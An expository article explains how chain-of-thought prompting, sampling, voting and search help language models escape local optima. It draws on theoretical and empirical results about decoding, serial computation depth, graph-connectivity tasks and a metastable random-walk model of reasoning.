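# Chain-of-thought prompting and search over intermediate steps as ways to escape local optima in learned models

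## What does it mean for a language model to be stuck at a local optimum?

Chain-of-thought prompting, introduced under that name in 2022, has a large language model write out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. Researchers have since built search methods on it, in which a program has the model write several partial solutions, scores them, and returns to an earlier step when one fails. One explanation of why these methods help is that they let the model escape local optima. A local optimum is a solution that no small change can improve, although a better one exists farther away. A model that writes from left to right may commit early to a plausible but wrong step and build everything afterwards on it. Whether a language model can be stuck at a local optimum depends on which changes count as small and what makes one solution better than another.

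### How a model writes text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding method (the rule that turns these probabilities into text) picks one token and appends it, and the model then computes new probabilities for the longer text. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole output. With x for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the output tokens,

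P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, draw the possible outputs as a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch adds a token, and each node stands for the text up to that point. The sentence "cats are playful." is one path through the tree, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along its branches. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, points out that a program could in principle find the most probable output by computing the probability of every path. This is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of only ten tokens. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, show that finding the most probable output is NP-hard in the worst case, even though computing the probability of any given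 output is easy, so an efficient algorithm that always works is unlikely to exist.

So decoding methods use shortcuts. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The model computes a raw score u for each token, and the token's probability is exp(u/T) divided by the sum of exp(u/T) over all tokens. At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even, and as T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

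*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a good reason not to think of sampling as greedy decoding with added noise. If the top token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, sampling reproduces the greedy text only about once in 2,900 tries. Like greedy decoding, sampling at T = 1 chooses one token at a time, but its outputs are exact draws from the model's distribution over whole texts, so a text with probability 0.01 turns up one time in a hundred. Greedy decoding lacks this property because it looks only one step ahead.

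Neither method changes text the model has already written. A model may write "wait, that is wrong" and start a calculation again, but the faulty lines stay in the text it uses to compute every later probability.

### Chain of thought

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a handful of worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, the steps of a solution and the answer. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after examples that showed only answers, but after examples that showed steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can also lead a model to write out steps without any examples.

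On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the share of problems that the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time solved. It did not help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led one model to a wrong answer. In 46% of them, the reasoning was nearly right, and fixing a small mistake, such as an arithmetic error or a missing step, would have corrected the answer. The other 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence, and much of the chain would have had to be replaced. These failures are closer to what people mean when they call a model stuck.

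Here, "local optimum" refers to the outputs that a model favours for a given prompt. In an older use of the phrase in machine learning, training settles on weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that no small adjustment improves, as measured by the training loss. Prompting changes the text and leaves the weights fixed. Even a model with the best possible training loss could favour a wrong first step on some question.

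### Search spaces and local optima

The section *State Spaces* in Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* defines a search problem as a set of states, a starting state, the actions available in each state, the state each action leads to, a goal test, and a criterion of quality. Reasoning in text fits this definition in at least two ways. The states can be unfinished texts, where the search starts from the prompt and each action appends a step, or they can be complete solutions, where each action is an edit. In both cases, the goal is a complete solution with a correct answer, and a score ranks the candidates during the search.

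Hill climbing is the simplest way to search among complete solutions. It starts with one candidate, compares all the candidates that one allowed change can produce, moves to the best, and repeats until no change helps. For example, a planner of delivery routes might swap two stops at a time and keep any swap that shortens the trip. Hill climbing halts at a local optimum, which the textbook defines as a candidate that no possible successor improves on. This definition includes the global optimum, which is the best candidate of all, but only the other local optima are a problem.

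The two basic remedies both use randomness. A random restart abandons the current candidate and begins again from a random one. A random walk mixes random moves with improving ones, so the search sometimes accepts a worse candidate on the way to a better one; simulated annealing is a version that makes such moves rarer over time. The textbook's section *Local Search* compares the two remedies on a pair of simple landscapes. Restarts do well when there are a few broad valleys, since one restart will eventually begin in the deepest valley. Random walks do better when the ground is jagged, with many shallow dips, because a few random steps are enough to climb out of a dip, while a restart soon gets caught in another. Nobody can see which kind of landscape they have when it has thousands of dimensions, so practitioners try several methods and see what works.

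### A worked example

Suppose a model solves a problem in two steps. The first step is A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. After A, there are four possible second steps, each with probability 0.25. After B, there are two, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

| First step | Ending | Probability of the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | a₁, a₂, a₃ or a₄ (0.25 each) | 0.15 each |
| B (0.4) | b₁ (0.9) | 0.36 |
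| B (0.4) | b₂ (0.1) | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding chooses A, which has probability 0.6, over B, which has 0.4. Whichever ending it then chooses, the full text has probability 0.15, while the text B b₁ is more than twice as probable. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes this as a general fault of greedy search, which can miss high-probability words that come only after a lower-probability one.

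Whether the greedy text, say A a₁, is a local optimum depends on which changes count as a single move. If a move can only swap the ending, the text is a local optimum, because the other endings after A also score 0.15. The same is true if a move can change either step but not both, because replacing A with B while keeping a₁ gives a text that the model never writes. But if a move can cut the text back to the start and rewrite everything from there, A a₁ is no longer a local optimum, because the higher-scoring B b₁ is one move away. That move is called backtracking, and tree search methods use it systematically.

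Lowering the temperature does not help either. Sampling produces B b₁ 36% of the time at T = 1, but only about 30% of the time at T = 0.5, where the probability of A rises to about 0.69. At T = 0, it never produces B b₁. A lower temperature favors the likelier option at each step separately, and in this example the likelier first step is A, which is the wrong one.

Huang and colleagues showed that greedy decoding is certain to find a text whose probability is above one half. At every step, that text accounts for more than half the probability of all texts that begin the same way, so its next token also has a probability above one half and greedy decoding picks it. When no text has a probability above one half, greedy decoding can miss the most likely one, as it does here, where that text has a probability of 0.36. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, describe this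 failure as a locally optimal token trapping a decoder that cannot look ahead.

The guarantee is of little use for long outputs. If the model gives each token of a text a probability of 0.99, the probability of the whole text drops below one half after 69 tokens, which is a few sentences. Greedy decoding could therefore often miss the most probable text, but there is little direct evidence on how often it does. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, looked for cases in which a model gave a correct reference solution a higher probability than its own greedy answer, and found little sign of them. But they used a single puzzle about trains and measured the reference solution under a different prompt, which makes the two probabilities hard to compare.

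### Probability and correctness are different scores

So far the score has been the probability the model assigns to a text. Users usually care about a different score, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A search can do well on one score and badly on the other.

Suppose the problem in the example is the one about the apples, and all four endings after A reach the correct answer, 9, in different words, while b₁ reaches 27. The model then gives the answer 9 a total probability of 0.6, divided among four texts. A perfect search for the most probable single text escapes from A, finds B b₁ and returns the wrong answer. If the answers were swapped, the same escape would correct a mistake, but the probabilities in the table would be the same.

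*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* makes the stronger criticism that maximising probability is the wrong objective, not merely an imperfect one, because looking for the single most probable text makes sense only if every other text is equally bad. Under that assumption, a rewording of the right solution would count for no more than gibberish.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured how the probability of an answer relates to its correctness, using eight decoding methods, six benchmarks and open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Across the different questions of one benchmark, more probable outputs were often more likely to be correct, most clearly on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Among 32 answers to the same question, this pattern mostly disappeared. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive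 average. A plausible reason is that easy questions draw answers that are both probable and correct, which creates a correlation across questions but not among answers to the same question. A search for a better answer, however, always works within one question. Changing a method's settings almost always produced more probable text but did not reliably produce more correct answers.

Huang and colleagues had reported more encouraging results. When they drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probability under the model, accuracy was often better than with greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Huang and colleagues illustrate the link between probability and correctness with MATH, the larger collection from which MATH500 comes, and Zenn and Geiping found the link stronger wherever a model already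 answered more questions correctly. Probability seems to be a usable guide to correctness on mathematics that a model can mostly do, and a poor one elsewhere. The later study is limited because it capped outputs at 3,072 tokens and ran most of its tests without the long chains of thought written by reasoning models, which are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to think at length before they answer.

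### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest alternative to a more sophisticated search is parallel sampling, which generates several complete solutions independently. One way to choose among them is a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. It needs no outside help and, unlike a search for the most probable text, counts different wordings of the same answer together. In the apple example, the vote converges on 9 as the number of attempts grows. Zenn and Geiping found that with ordinary low-temperature sampling, a plain vote did better than one that gave probable texts more weight.

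Best-of-n draws n attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. The score can be the model's own probability, as in the experiment with 50 answers, or it can come from a verifier, a program or model that judges whether a step or an answer is correct. For code, the verifier can be a set of tests. Xiao and Zhu warn that the n attempts often say much the same thing in different words, which leaves even a good verifier little to choose from.

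Pass@k measures what an ideal choice could achieve. It is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. For one problem on which each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Now suppose b₁ gives the correct answer in the worked example, and the four endings after A all give the same wrong one. Then p = 0.36, and at least one of ten attempts is correct 99% of the time. But a majority vote tends to choose the wrong answer, and more attempts make that more likely. A reliable verifier could pick out a correct attempt whenever there is one, but without some way to tell which attempt is right, a high pass@k is of little use to a user.

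Researchers have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting the observed success rate into the formula gives too low a figure on average. The standard remedy is to draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, the naive estimate is 0.41 and the corrected one is 0.5. For a whole benchmark, researchers have to estimate pass@k for each problem and then average the results. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@k is 0.5 for every k, but applying the formula to the average success rate would give a figure that approaches 1 as k grows.

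Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent draws for the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states. Ten separate samples meet this condition, but ten tries within one long chain of thought do not, because the model writes each new try with the earlier ones in its context. This may help if the model avoids an approach that failed, or hurt if it repeats that approach.

Independent sampling is the language model's version of a random restart. *Local Search* observes that runs after a restart are independent, so their combined chance of success can be calculated in advance: a procedure that works 20% of the time reaches 99% after 21 runs. The same arithmetic applies to samples, but a classical restart picks its starting point at random from the whole space, while each new sample comes from the same model with the same probabilities. If the model has a one in a thousand chance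 of producing the right approach, it takes 693 samples to have an even chance of seeing it at least once.

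## Why can one long chain of thought solve problems that many short ones cannot?

Drawing more samples helps only if each sample has some chance of being correct. On some problems a short chain of thought has almost no chance, while a longer one succeeds nearly every time. The intermediate steps in a longer chain can connect facts that the model learned separately, and they can give the model more computation. Neither requires trying an alternative or going back, so a longer chain may succeed without exploring more of the search space.

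### Connecting facts that rarely appear together

Writing out steps can improve an answer even though it adds no new information about the world. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) traces the benefit to the training data. Documents usually cover a few closely related topics. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate there, but a page about a country rarely mentions the climate of its capital. A model asked about the climate of France's capital may do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris, because each step then uses a connection that is common in its training data.

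Let A be the country, B its capital and C the climate. If C depends on A only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A),

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. A model that has rarely seen A and C together will estimate the left side badly, but it may know both factors on the right well. Writing down a value for B and then predicting C samples one term of the sum, and averaging over several such chains approximates the whole.

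Prystawski and colleagues prove that estimating a probability through intermediate steps is more accurate than estimating it directly, for a row of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Their idealised learner is trained only on neighbouring pairs, with an objective that also pulls every estimate towards a uniform guess. If two variables never appear together in training, the direct estimate is therefore uniform. For neighbours, the estimate is a mixture of the true probability and the uniform one. Chaining the neighbours' estimates gives another such mixture, with a weight λ between 0 and 1 on the true probability, and its squared error is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate. If λ is 0.6, the squared error is 16% of the direct estimate's.

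They then trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on networks of 100 binary variables. Each training example showed a cluster of nearby variables, and 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared in the same example. The models estimated probabilities for those pairs much better when they wrote out intermediate variables first. They did about as well with variables they chose themselves as with the ideal ones, while irrelevant variables did not help. The advantage largely disappeared when each training example showed nearly all the variables. For related pairs that had appeared together in the clusters, the models were almost perfect without intermediate steps.

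These worlds are simple and very different from ordinary text, but they show that intermediate steps can help without any search. The model follows connections it already knows. This does not explain how it would recover from a wrong step.

### A fixed amount of serial computation per token

The other explanation is that a transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, and each position can draw on earlier ones, but results move only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, and there are too many steps for one pass, the model has to write out intermediate results as text.

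In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit as the length of the longest sequence of simple operations, each waiting for the one before, that a model can perform between one token and the next. Adding n numbers counts as about log₂ n operations, because pairs can be added in parallel. For Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the limit is at most 8,482 + 16 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, or 8,754 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the length of the prompt raises this bound by only 16, but each token the model writes allows another pass of several thousand operations.

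The limit has not changed much. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that a similar measure largely follows the number of layers in open models and has grown slowly. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Complexity theory describes what a limit of this kind rules out. The relevant class of problems is TC⁰, which contains those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. The number of gates may grow only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the input length), and besides the usual AND, OR and NOT there are gates that output the majority of their inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results for transformers whose numerical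 precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, n:

| Length of the chain of thought | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or proportional to log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Only problems solvable in time proportional to n² |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) concludes that a logarithmic number of steps adds little power, but a linear number adds more on problems that are sequential by nature.

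Two caveats apply to these results. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, although most complexity theorists believe it is. More important in practice, the positive results show only that a suitable transformer exists, and training may not find it.

Measurements on real models fit the theory loosely. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared the accuracy of three older open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, when they used a chain of thought and when a cap on output left almost no room for steps. The chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, but by only 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests that depend more on recalling facts. As problems required more serial steps, accuracy stayed roughly level with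 a chain of thought but fell without one. However, the models may have seen some of the multiple-choice questions in training, and one would also expect the mathematics results if the steps mainly connected familiar facts.

Some experimental models do serial computation in latent form, feeding their internal states back through the network instead of writing tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) treats a calculation as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results. A chain of thought works through the nodes one at a time, so its length grows with the size of the graph, while a latent model can compute many nodes at once, so the number of passes grows only with the graph's depth. For instance, adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but only three rounds. In tests on arithmetic expressions, a latent model reached 99.4% accuracy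 with four passes, while a chain-of-thought model reached 82.5% with 64 steps.

A written chain of thought can run randomised algorithms because each token is a random draw. For example, it can estimate how many solutions a problem has by sampling some of them. The latent models that Xu and Sato analyse reason deterministically between output tokens, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory they cannot match this ability. A search also needs random draws to explore, but the gain from extra serial steps does not depend on them.

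### Long chains against votes over short ones

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph problem to study whether many short chains can replace one long chain, a question the evidence above does not settle. A graph here is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. The model receives a list of edges in random order and three vertices, s, t₁ and t₂. Exactly one of t₁ and t₂ is connected to s by some path, and the model has to decide which. Guessing is right half the time. Whichever answer is correct, some path proves it. If the question were only whether two vertices are connected, no path could prove that the answer is no.

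Their first theorem compares one long chain of thought with many short ones, for transformers of fixed depth and limited precision. One chain whose length is polynomial in the number of vertices, n, can solve every instance, because it is long enough to carry out breadth-first search, which visits all the vertices near s before those farther away. But a majority vote over chains of constant length does not reliably beat guessing, even if the number of chains grows polynomially with n.

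The negative half depends on the unproven assumption that TC⁰ does not contain all of L, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n. A chain of constant length is a fixed number of fixed-depth circuits in a row, so it is itself a fixed-depth circuit, with random bits for the sampling. The vote adds a single majority gate, and a standard technique removes the random bits. So if the vote could solve the problem, a TC⁰ circuit could too.

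Such a circuit could then decide whether any two vertices s and t in an ordinary graph are connected. The test uses two copies of the graph with shuffled labels, and the circuit must pick which copy's t is connected to the s in the first copy. If s and t are connected in the original graph, the circuit always picks the t in the same copy as s. If they are not, the shuffled labels hide which t that is, so the circuit picks it only half the time on average. Repeating the test with new shuffles distinguishes the two cases. Because connectivity is one of the hardest problems in L, a TC⁰ circuit for it would yield one for every problem in L, which contradicts the assumption.

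The theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees that the vote fails on some graph at infinitely many sizes, but not that it fails on a typical graph. It also applies only to chains of constant length, while the short chains people use in practice can run to hundreds of tokens.

### Paths and forks

To study chains of intermediate length, Mirtaheri and colleagues replace the transformer with the simpler Vertex Query Model, in which an algorithm can learn about the graph only by naming a vertex and receiving a list of its neighbours. They assume that a chain of thought can do no more than such an algorithm could with a number of queries proportional to the chain's length. Earlier work makes this plausible, since transformers of fixed depth have trouble following several edges in one pass. But the assumption is a heuristic, and they acknowledge that they have not proved it holds for transformers.

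The simplest case is a graph made of two separate paths, each with L vertices. The start vertex s is at one end of the first path. One of the two targets, t₁ or t₂, is at the other end of that path, and the other target is at an end of the second path. An algorithm that starts at s and moves to the next neighbour each time needs at most L − 1 queries to find which target is on the same path as s. Any algorithm that makes (L − 2)/2 queries or fewer is correct with probability exactly one half. For paths of 100 vertices, 99 queries are enough to be certain, but 49 queries give only a 50% chance of a correct answer.

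Each path has L − 1 links between neighbouring positions, and each vertex is an end of at most two of them. So after (L − 2)/2 queries, there is at least one place along the paths where the algorithm has queried neither end of the link on either path. The two paths might continue straight on there or cross over to each other's second half, and both possibilities fit everything the algorithm has seen.

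A majority vote does not help here, because on average the short runs do not favour the right answer. A verifier that checks for a complete path from s to t₁ or t₂ does not help either, because no short run is long enough to contain one. The long chain succeeds by starting at one end of a path and following it, without making any choices, so its advantage comes entirely from the number of steps.

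Mirtaheri and colleagues also analyse "bridge" graphs to address the possible objection that short runs fail only because they cannot reach the end. In these graphs, the route from s passes through d forks. Each fork offers a short branch of length l and a long branch of length 2l, which meet again at the next fork, so the shortest route has length ld. The algorithm now has to explore outwards from s, and it cannot tell the branches apart until it has followed one for l steps.

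Suppose there are ten forks, and a chain is just long enough for the shortest route. It reaches the end only if it guesses the short branch at every fork, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If it guesses between t₁ and t₂ whenever it falls short, it is right about 50.05% of the time, and a majority vote would need nearly 200,000 such chains to reach an accuracy of two thirds. Best-of-n with a verifier that recognises a complete path needs 710 chains for an even chance of finding one. A single chain of twice the length reaches the end even if it takes the long branch at every fork.

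The theorem extends this to chains somewhat longer than the shortest route. An algorithm that took the long branch half the time would need 1.5ld queries on average. For any δ between 0 and 1, an algorithm with (1 − δ) × 1.5ld queries is correct with probability at most 1/2 + exp(−0.75δ²d), so the number of runs a majority vote needs grows exponentially with d. With (1 + δ) × 2ld queries, some algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−0.5δ²d).

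Bridge graphs involve some exploration, because an algorithm may follow the wrong branch and turn back. But a wrong turn mostly just causes a delay, since both branches lead to the next fork. A long enough chain can therefore recover from bad guesses, while a short one must guess correctly at nearly every fork.

### Experiments with trained models

Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with dead ends. Some models learned from only the shortest path, some from a longer path found by a search, and some from the full list of vertices visited in a depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it can before backtracking. All had the same number of training tokens. On graphs of depth 5, the largest in the experiment, the models trained on full searches produced a valid chain from s to the right vertex every time. Those trained on the longer paths did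 so 11% of the time, and those trained on shortest paths never did.

The models trained on shortest paths had apparently not learned to identify which branch was short. Their success rates across graphs of different depths matched those of a random choice at each fork, which would find the shortest path once in 768 tries on a graph of depth 5. Sampling many chains from these models raised accuracy only as fast as repeated guessing, so the number of samples needed to match one long chain grew exponentially with depth.

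This comparison changes the training examples as well as the length. A model trained only on short paths has learned little about how to continue after a wrong turn. A fairer test uses the model trained on full searches and limits how much it may write. Below a certain length, even a large increase in the number of samples could not make up for a small cut in the length of each. When compute was matched by total tokens in this test, one longer chain always did better than several shorter ones. Matching by tokens somewhat favours long chains, however, because the compute a transformer uses for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

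Training can also lengthen the chains. The researchers took the model trained on found paths, sampled its solutions on graphs of depth 3, kept those that passed a check, and trained it further on them. After four rounds, the share of valid chains had risen from 21% to 92%, and the chains had become longer. Some of the chains the model learned from included backtracking, which its original examples did not.

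The team then tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, and two others of the same size on 32 random labellings of a small bridge graph. They made the models write 4,096 tokens, inserting "wait" whenever a model tried to stop. They cut the chains off at various points, forced an answer, and took majority votes over up to 64 chains. All three models needed roughly a thousand tokens to do noticeably better than chance, and voting over more chains barely helped when the chains were shorter than that. The results on graphs made of two paths were similar.

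The problem probably requires fewer tokens than the thousand-token threshold suggests. The models used many of their early tokens to describe a general approach, with no indication that the chain would be cut off. A model trained to work within a small token limit might have used those tokens better. The experiment shows that cutting off long chains and voting over the fragments works poorly, but it is weaker evidence about chains written to be short.

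Mirtaheri and colleagues found that lengthening a chain of thought has diminishing returns, so once chains are long enough, sampling more of them is a better use of compute. This makes sense, because a chain that has already worked out the route gains little from more tokens, while a vote across several chains can still correct occasional mistakes. They limit their claim to graph connectivity and expect the best mix of length and sampling to differ between problems, as comparisons on mathematics and code confirm.

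### A test in which the plan is given

The bridge experiments combine extra computation with some exploration. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolates the computation with a task that requires no exploration. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns common words numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives one or more words and must look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The steps and their order are given, so the model only has to carry them out correctly.

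Models that had to answer directly could add only a few numbers at once. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100 with a chain of thought. GPT-5 completed 2,176, the most of any model in the 2025 comparison.

Sinha and colleagues then asked whether voting could replace the chain of thought. They gave Gemma 3 12B two words per turn and sampled direct answers until together they used as many tokens as an average chain of thought. The majority vote was only slightly more accurate than a single direct answer and much less accurate than the chain of thought. Repeating the same short calculation does little to make the right total the most common answer.

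This is a small test of one model on one kind of task, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. The theory of serial computation also can't fully explain the result. Adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, so a transformer could in principle learn to do it in one pass, and the failure reflects what current models have learned rather than a proven limit. The researchers therefore added a task believed to lie outside TC⁰, multiplying a series of 2 × 2 matrices. The models did much better with a chain of thought, without which none could reliably multiply even two matrices.

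In both tasks, each step has one correct result and the prompt fixes the order of the steps, so the model has no alternative approaches to compare and no dead ends to escape. The longer chain helps because the model can write down each result and use it in the next step. A gain from length is therefore not in itself evidence that a model has explored anything.

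## How can reasoning be modelled as a random walk that gets trapped and escapes?

In tasks like running addition, the model can produce the next step and only needs space to write it out. On harder problems, it may have to find the right step by chance. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of reasoning as a random walk that spends most of its time among closely related statements and only occasionally moves to something new. The paper derives how long the walk takes to reach its goal and how much search can reduce that time.

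### States, clusters and hard steps

Each state in the model is an assertion, such as a sentence or an equation, and each move is a reasoning step. The walk is a Markov chain, so the probabilities of the next move depend only on the current state. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect assertions that mean roughly the same thing. Hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, are rare and lead to assertions with a new meaning.

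The states therefore form K clusters with about M states each. Within a cluster, there are so many easy steps that the walk's position soon stops depending on where it started, and the walk spends a similar share of its time in every state. Only a few states in each cluster have a hard step leading out, and the probability of taking that step is proportional to a small number ε, so the walk would never leave its first cluster if ε were zero.

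Mathematicians call such a system metastable because it can look settled for a long time before it suddenly changes. The formal definition uses one representative state from each cluster. As the clusters grow, the chance that a walk starting at one representative reaches another before returning to its start becomes negligible compared with the chance that a walk starting at a non-representative state reaches some representative before returning to its start.

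A cluster resembles a local optimum in that small moves rarely lead out of it. But this walk does not follow a score, so it stays in a cluster because exits are rare, whereas a search stays at a local optimum because everything nearby is worse.

### How long the walk takes

The hitting time of a target is the number of steps a random process takes to first reach it. Suppose a cluster has ten states, only one has a hard step leading out, and the walk takes that step one time in 1,000 when it is in that state. The walk is there about a tenth of the time, so its chance of leaving the cluster at each step is about 1 in 10,000, and it stays for about 10,000 steps on average. If the problem needs five such hard steps in a row, the walk takes about 50,000 steps on average.

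Kim and colleagues prove the general version. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected time to leave one cluster is of order M/ε, and the expected hitting time for a typical problem is of order KM/ε. They assume that a typical problem needs a number of hard steps proportional to K, so the hitting time is at least about K stays of length M/ε.

It could be much longer, because the walk may leave a cluster in the wrong direction. To rule this out, they assume that a walk starting from any state has at least an order-ε chance of reaching any other given cluster before returning to that state. The walk visits the roughly KM states about equally often, so it returns to its starting state every KM steps on average. If each round trip has an order-ε chance of reaching the target, the walk needs about 1/ε round trips, which again gives KM/ε steps.

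The formula holds only when ε is below a limit of order 1/(M(log M)⁴). Below that limit, the walk explores its cluster thoroughly before it leaves.

Since ε is in the denominator, making hard steps more likely shortens the walk. However, favouring unlikely steps in general does not work, because many of them stay inside a cluster. Raising the temperature has this drawback, since it makes every unlikely step more likely.

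### Finding the hard steps

Kim and colleagues propose a search that separates the hard steps from the merely unlikely ones. It starts several walks from the same random state and records the states each one visits over roughly the first M(log M)² steps. By then, most walks will have covered the whole cluster without leaving it, so the states common to all of them reliably identify the cluster. The walks then continue, and when one reaches a state outside this set, the search records that step as hard and stops the walk. Repeating this from about K log K random starting points covers every cluster, and with high probability the search finds all the hard steps and no others.

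The search needs no verifier because it rewards a step for leaving the cluster, whether or not the step helps with any particular problem. This is harmless in a graph where every step is a valid inference, but in a real language model many rare steps are mistakes, and the reward would encourage those too.

One way to use the results is to keep a separate record of the hard steps and scale up their probabilities whenever the walk could take one. This can raise ε to the limit above, and the expected time falls in proportion. In the ten-state example, tripling the probability of every hard step would cut the expected time from 50,000 steps to about 17,000.

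The other way is to train the model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for each recorded hard step and 0 for anything else. Kim and colleagues prove that this raises ε almost to the limit while barely changing the model's other probabilities. The proof is for a very simple model, so experiments would have to test whether reinforcement learning has this effect on real language models.

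The search takes on the order of KM/ε steps, about as many as the original walk needs to solve one problem, so it saves time only when many problems share the same graph.

A distilled model can be even faster. Kim and colleagues let the original model run for a long time, record how often it moves from one cluster's representative to another's, and train a small model on those records. They then rescale time so that the small model does not wait in each cluster. Its expected hitting time is at most proportional to K, regardless of how large the clusters are or how rare the hard steps were. It has K² parameters instead of (KM)², which for five clusters of ten states means 25 instead of 2,500. It produces an outline, a list of clusters to pass through in order, and another model has to fill in the easy steps. This result also assumes that all the hard steps into a cluster arrive at the same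 state.

### Why looking nearby is not enough

Kim and colleagues use a second task to study whether a model could skip the long search and identify the hard steps by examining its own chain of thought. Every possible step has an operation, such as swapping true and false, but only the operations on hard steps count. Given a path, a learner has to report the final value. Counting one swap too many reverses the answer, so the learner has to identify exactly which steps are hard.

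A learner with access to the whole graph can run the search and solve the task. The theorem covers learners that see only the path, or the path and everything within a fixed number of steps of it, including all the probabilities there. If such a learner trains on a polynomial number of slightly noisy gradients, it does almost no better than guessing, and its advantage shrinks exponentially as K grows. This is because a rare step to a new cluster looks the same from nearby as a rare step within the old one, and the learner could only tell them apart by exploring the whole cluster.

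This result covers learning from noisy gradients and does not show that every algorithm fails. It also assumes that every problem, not just the typical one, needs a number of hard steps proportional to K. Within those limits, it gives a reason why some tasks may need extensive search even when the model already knows every step.

### How well the assumptions fit language models

The theory takes the states as given, but text does not come divided into states. A language model's next step also depends on the whole text so far, not just on the latest assertion. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that the more often a model repeats a passage, the higher the probability it assigns to repeating it. In a real chain of thought, the chance of escape may therefore fall over time, while in the theory it stays the same.

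The choice of states also affects what a Markov model can be used to study. In *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) use a Markov model in which a problem consists of T steps in a fixed order, and ask how many worked examples a simple learner needs to predict the answer. Seeing the intermediate steps reduces that number roughly in proportion to T if every step follows the same rule, but may not reduce it at all if the rules differ. Their model does not address search because it has no clusters to escape from.

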